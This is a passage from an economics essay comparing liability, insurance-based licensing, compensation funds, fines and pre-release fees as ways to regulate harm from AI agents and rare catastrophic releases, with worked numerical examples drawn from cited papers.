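A licence that only allows or forbids a model controls scale even less, because a developer that obtains one pays nothing for further tasks. Weil would instead have the regulator decide how much liability insurance each model requires, based on the worst harm it could do. The developer could release the model if it could buy this insurance, or if its investors put up enough capital to cover the harm. The regulator would not need to know the probability of an accident, which the insurer would estimate, or the value of the model, which customers would show by paying or refusing to pay. If the premium rose with use, the licence would limit the number of tasks as well as the number of models.

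*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly many sectors should adopt a technology while people are still learning about its dangers. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Regulation that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. A government that could not set a separate tax for each use of AI might therefore keep agents out of the most dangerous uses for a few years.

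Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what each developer expects. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must experiment with it under controlled conditions. The regulator would then use the results of any experiment to approve or withdraw the system.

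In the model this produces the best outcome, but how much a trial reveals depends on how often accidents happen. In the $2 example, a trial of 1 million tasks would produce about 10 accidents, enough for a rough estimate. If the same expected harm came from one task in a billion doing $2bn of damage, the trial would almost certainly produce no accidents.

### Compensation funds

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a fund for victims who would struggle to win a lawsuit because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because the case would be too complex or expensive. The fund is modelled on financial guarantee schemes, and the AI industry would pay for at least part of it. They oppose making developers strictly liable merely to ensure that someone pays, because they think this would be too punitive and discourage innovation.

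The fund's effect on scale depends on who pays for it. If taxpayers do, the price stays at $2 a task and buyers choose 8 million tasks. If developers pay a levy of $2 a task, the price and output are the same as under strict liability. The American vaccine programme partly works this way, through its tax on each dose.

A levy gives developers much less reason to look for safer methods than strict liability does. Suppose six developers run 1 million tasks each and one of them halves its risk. The fund saves $1m a year and can cut the levy for everyone from $2 to about $1.83 a task. The safer developer saves about $167,000, whereas under strict liability it would save the whole $1m. The fund could charge safer developers less, but it would then have to trace accidents to particular developers, which many of its claimants could not do.

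The fund would be more useful alongside strict liability. If half of the victims could trace their losses, liability would add $1 to the price of a task, and a $1 levy could cover the other half's losses. Every victim would receive compensation, buyers would pay the right price of $4, and developers would keep part of the reward for improving safety.

Courts sometimes do something similar under *market-share liability*. Shavell explains in his 2005 survey that when several firms might have caused a loss, a court can make each pay in proportion to the probability that it was responsible, often estimated from its share of sales. If the court looks only at sales, firms with safer products pay too much. But if no precaution works and every developer's tasks are equally dangerous, dividing the loss by market share makes each developer pay the right amount.

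### Damages paid to the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) shows that strict liability works poorly in collisions between cars, because each owner both causes harm and suffers it. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each pays for the other's loss, both end up $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability. Each owner bears only half of the $50,000 that the accident costs society, so people travel too much and buy cars that are not safe enough. Making manufacturers strictly liable does not help, because they recover the damages from owners through a fee for each mile, which offsets the compensation owners receive.

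Shavell would have each owner, or the manufacturer, pay $25,000 to the state. Since the owners would also bear their own losses, each would face the full $50,000. They could insure against those losses, and he thinks insurance costs less than compensating people through lawsuits.

Both parties to an accident would then want to hide it, because reporting it would cost them money and bring them nothing. For self-driving cars, Shavell expects electronic systems to record all accidents and would require the systems to report them. He is unsure about using the rule elsewhere. Where one side causes accidents and the other suffers them, he thinks ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well.

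An agent that deletes a stranger's records fits that description. But if two companies' agents trade with each other and sometimes wreck both companies' records, the companies are in the same position as the two car owners. Such accidents would become more common as more businesses ran agents, and ordinary strict liability might then do little to reduce use. Logs could serve the same purpose as the car's recorder, but developers often control them.

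In his 2005 survey, Shavell also suggested fines in addition to ordinary damages. Damages for a death are usually based on lost earnings, so they are low for children and old people. A fine paid to the state could make up the difference, which would matter for AI accidents that kill people.

### Frequent small accidents

If agents kept causing one $200,000 accident in every 100,000 tasks, insurers would soon have enough claims to estimate the risk, and most developers could pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that matter in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape being sued, and administrative costs. The first two favour liability here. Liability is weaker on the other two, because some victims will never sue and legal costs could cancel the gain.

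The best choice could therefore depend on the size of each loss. If one task in 100 did $200 of damage, the expected harm would still be $2, but hardly any victim would sue. A tax or a levy would then raise the price much more effectively, and the levy would also compensate people if the fund could handle small claims cheaply. For $200,000 losses, strict liability seems the better starting point, with a small levy to cover accidents that nobody can trace.

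### One rare disaster

In the earlier example, strict liability did not prevent a release that had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and was worth $4bn to its developer and $2bn to customers. A $10bn fee charged before release would stop it, however little the developer owned.

The outcome then depends on the government's estimate of the risk. If it put the chance at 0.3 per cent, the fee would be $3bn and the release would go ahead. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, a correct fee of $5bn would stop a release worth $6bn in total, because the developer would not count its customers' gain. A licensing authority that counted all the benefits would allow that release. It would need to know only whether the chance was above 0.6 per cent, not the exact figure.

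Weil's licence works less well here than for small accidents. If the regulator required $1 trillion of insurance, no insurer would sell it, so the licence would in effect ban any developer without that much capital. If the regulator accepted the $10bn or so that insurers usually offer, the premium would be far too small to stop the release. By setting the amount of cover, the regulator would in effect decide whether the release went ahead, a judgement Weil wanted to leave largely to insurers.

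*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers pay a deposit before deploying a very powerful system and get it back once the system proves safe. In its model, two companies race to deploy a system worth V. The system is safe with probability π, the second company to deploy receives a share S of the value, and each company loses D in a disaster. This loss does not affect the race, because both companies suffer it whichever deploys first. If deployment costs I and the deposit is B, a company gains from going first only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)B) / (π(1 − 2S)).

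Suppose the system has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the second company would receive a quarter of its value, and deployment costs $10bn. Without a deposit, going first is worthwhile once the system is worth about $20bn. A deposit of $100bn raises that threshold to only about $22bn. The formula also adds the lost deposit to the company's losses from the disaster, which makes sense only if its owners survive. A non-refundable fee of $10bn would raise the threshold to about $40bn, even if the feared disaster were human extinction.

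The fee would have to apply to both companies. If only one of them owed it, the other could deploy first. Similarly, if one country required a licence and another did not, companies in the second country could deploy first. Weil thinks enforcing a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems would be extraordinarily difficult, and a worldwide fee would probably face many of the same obstacles.
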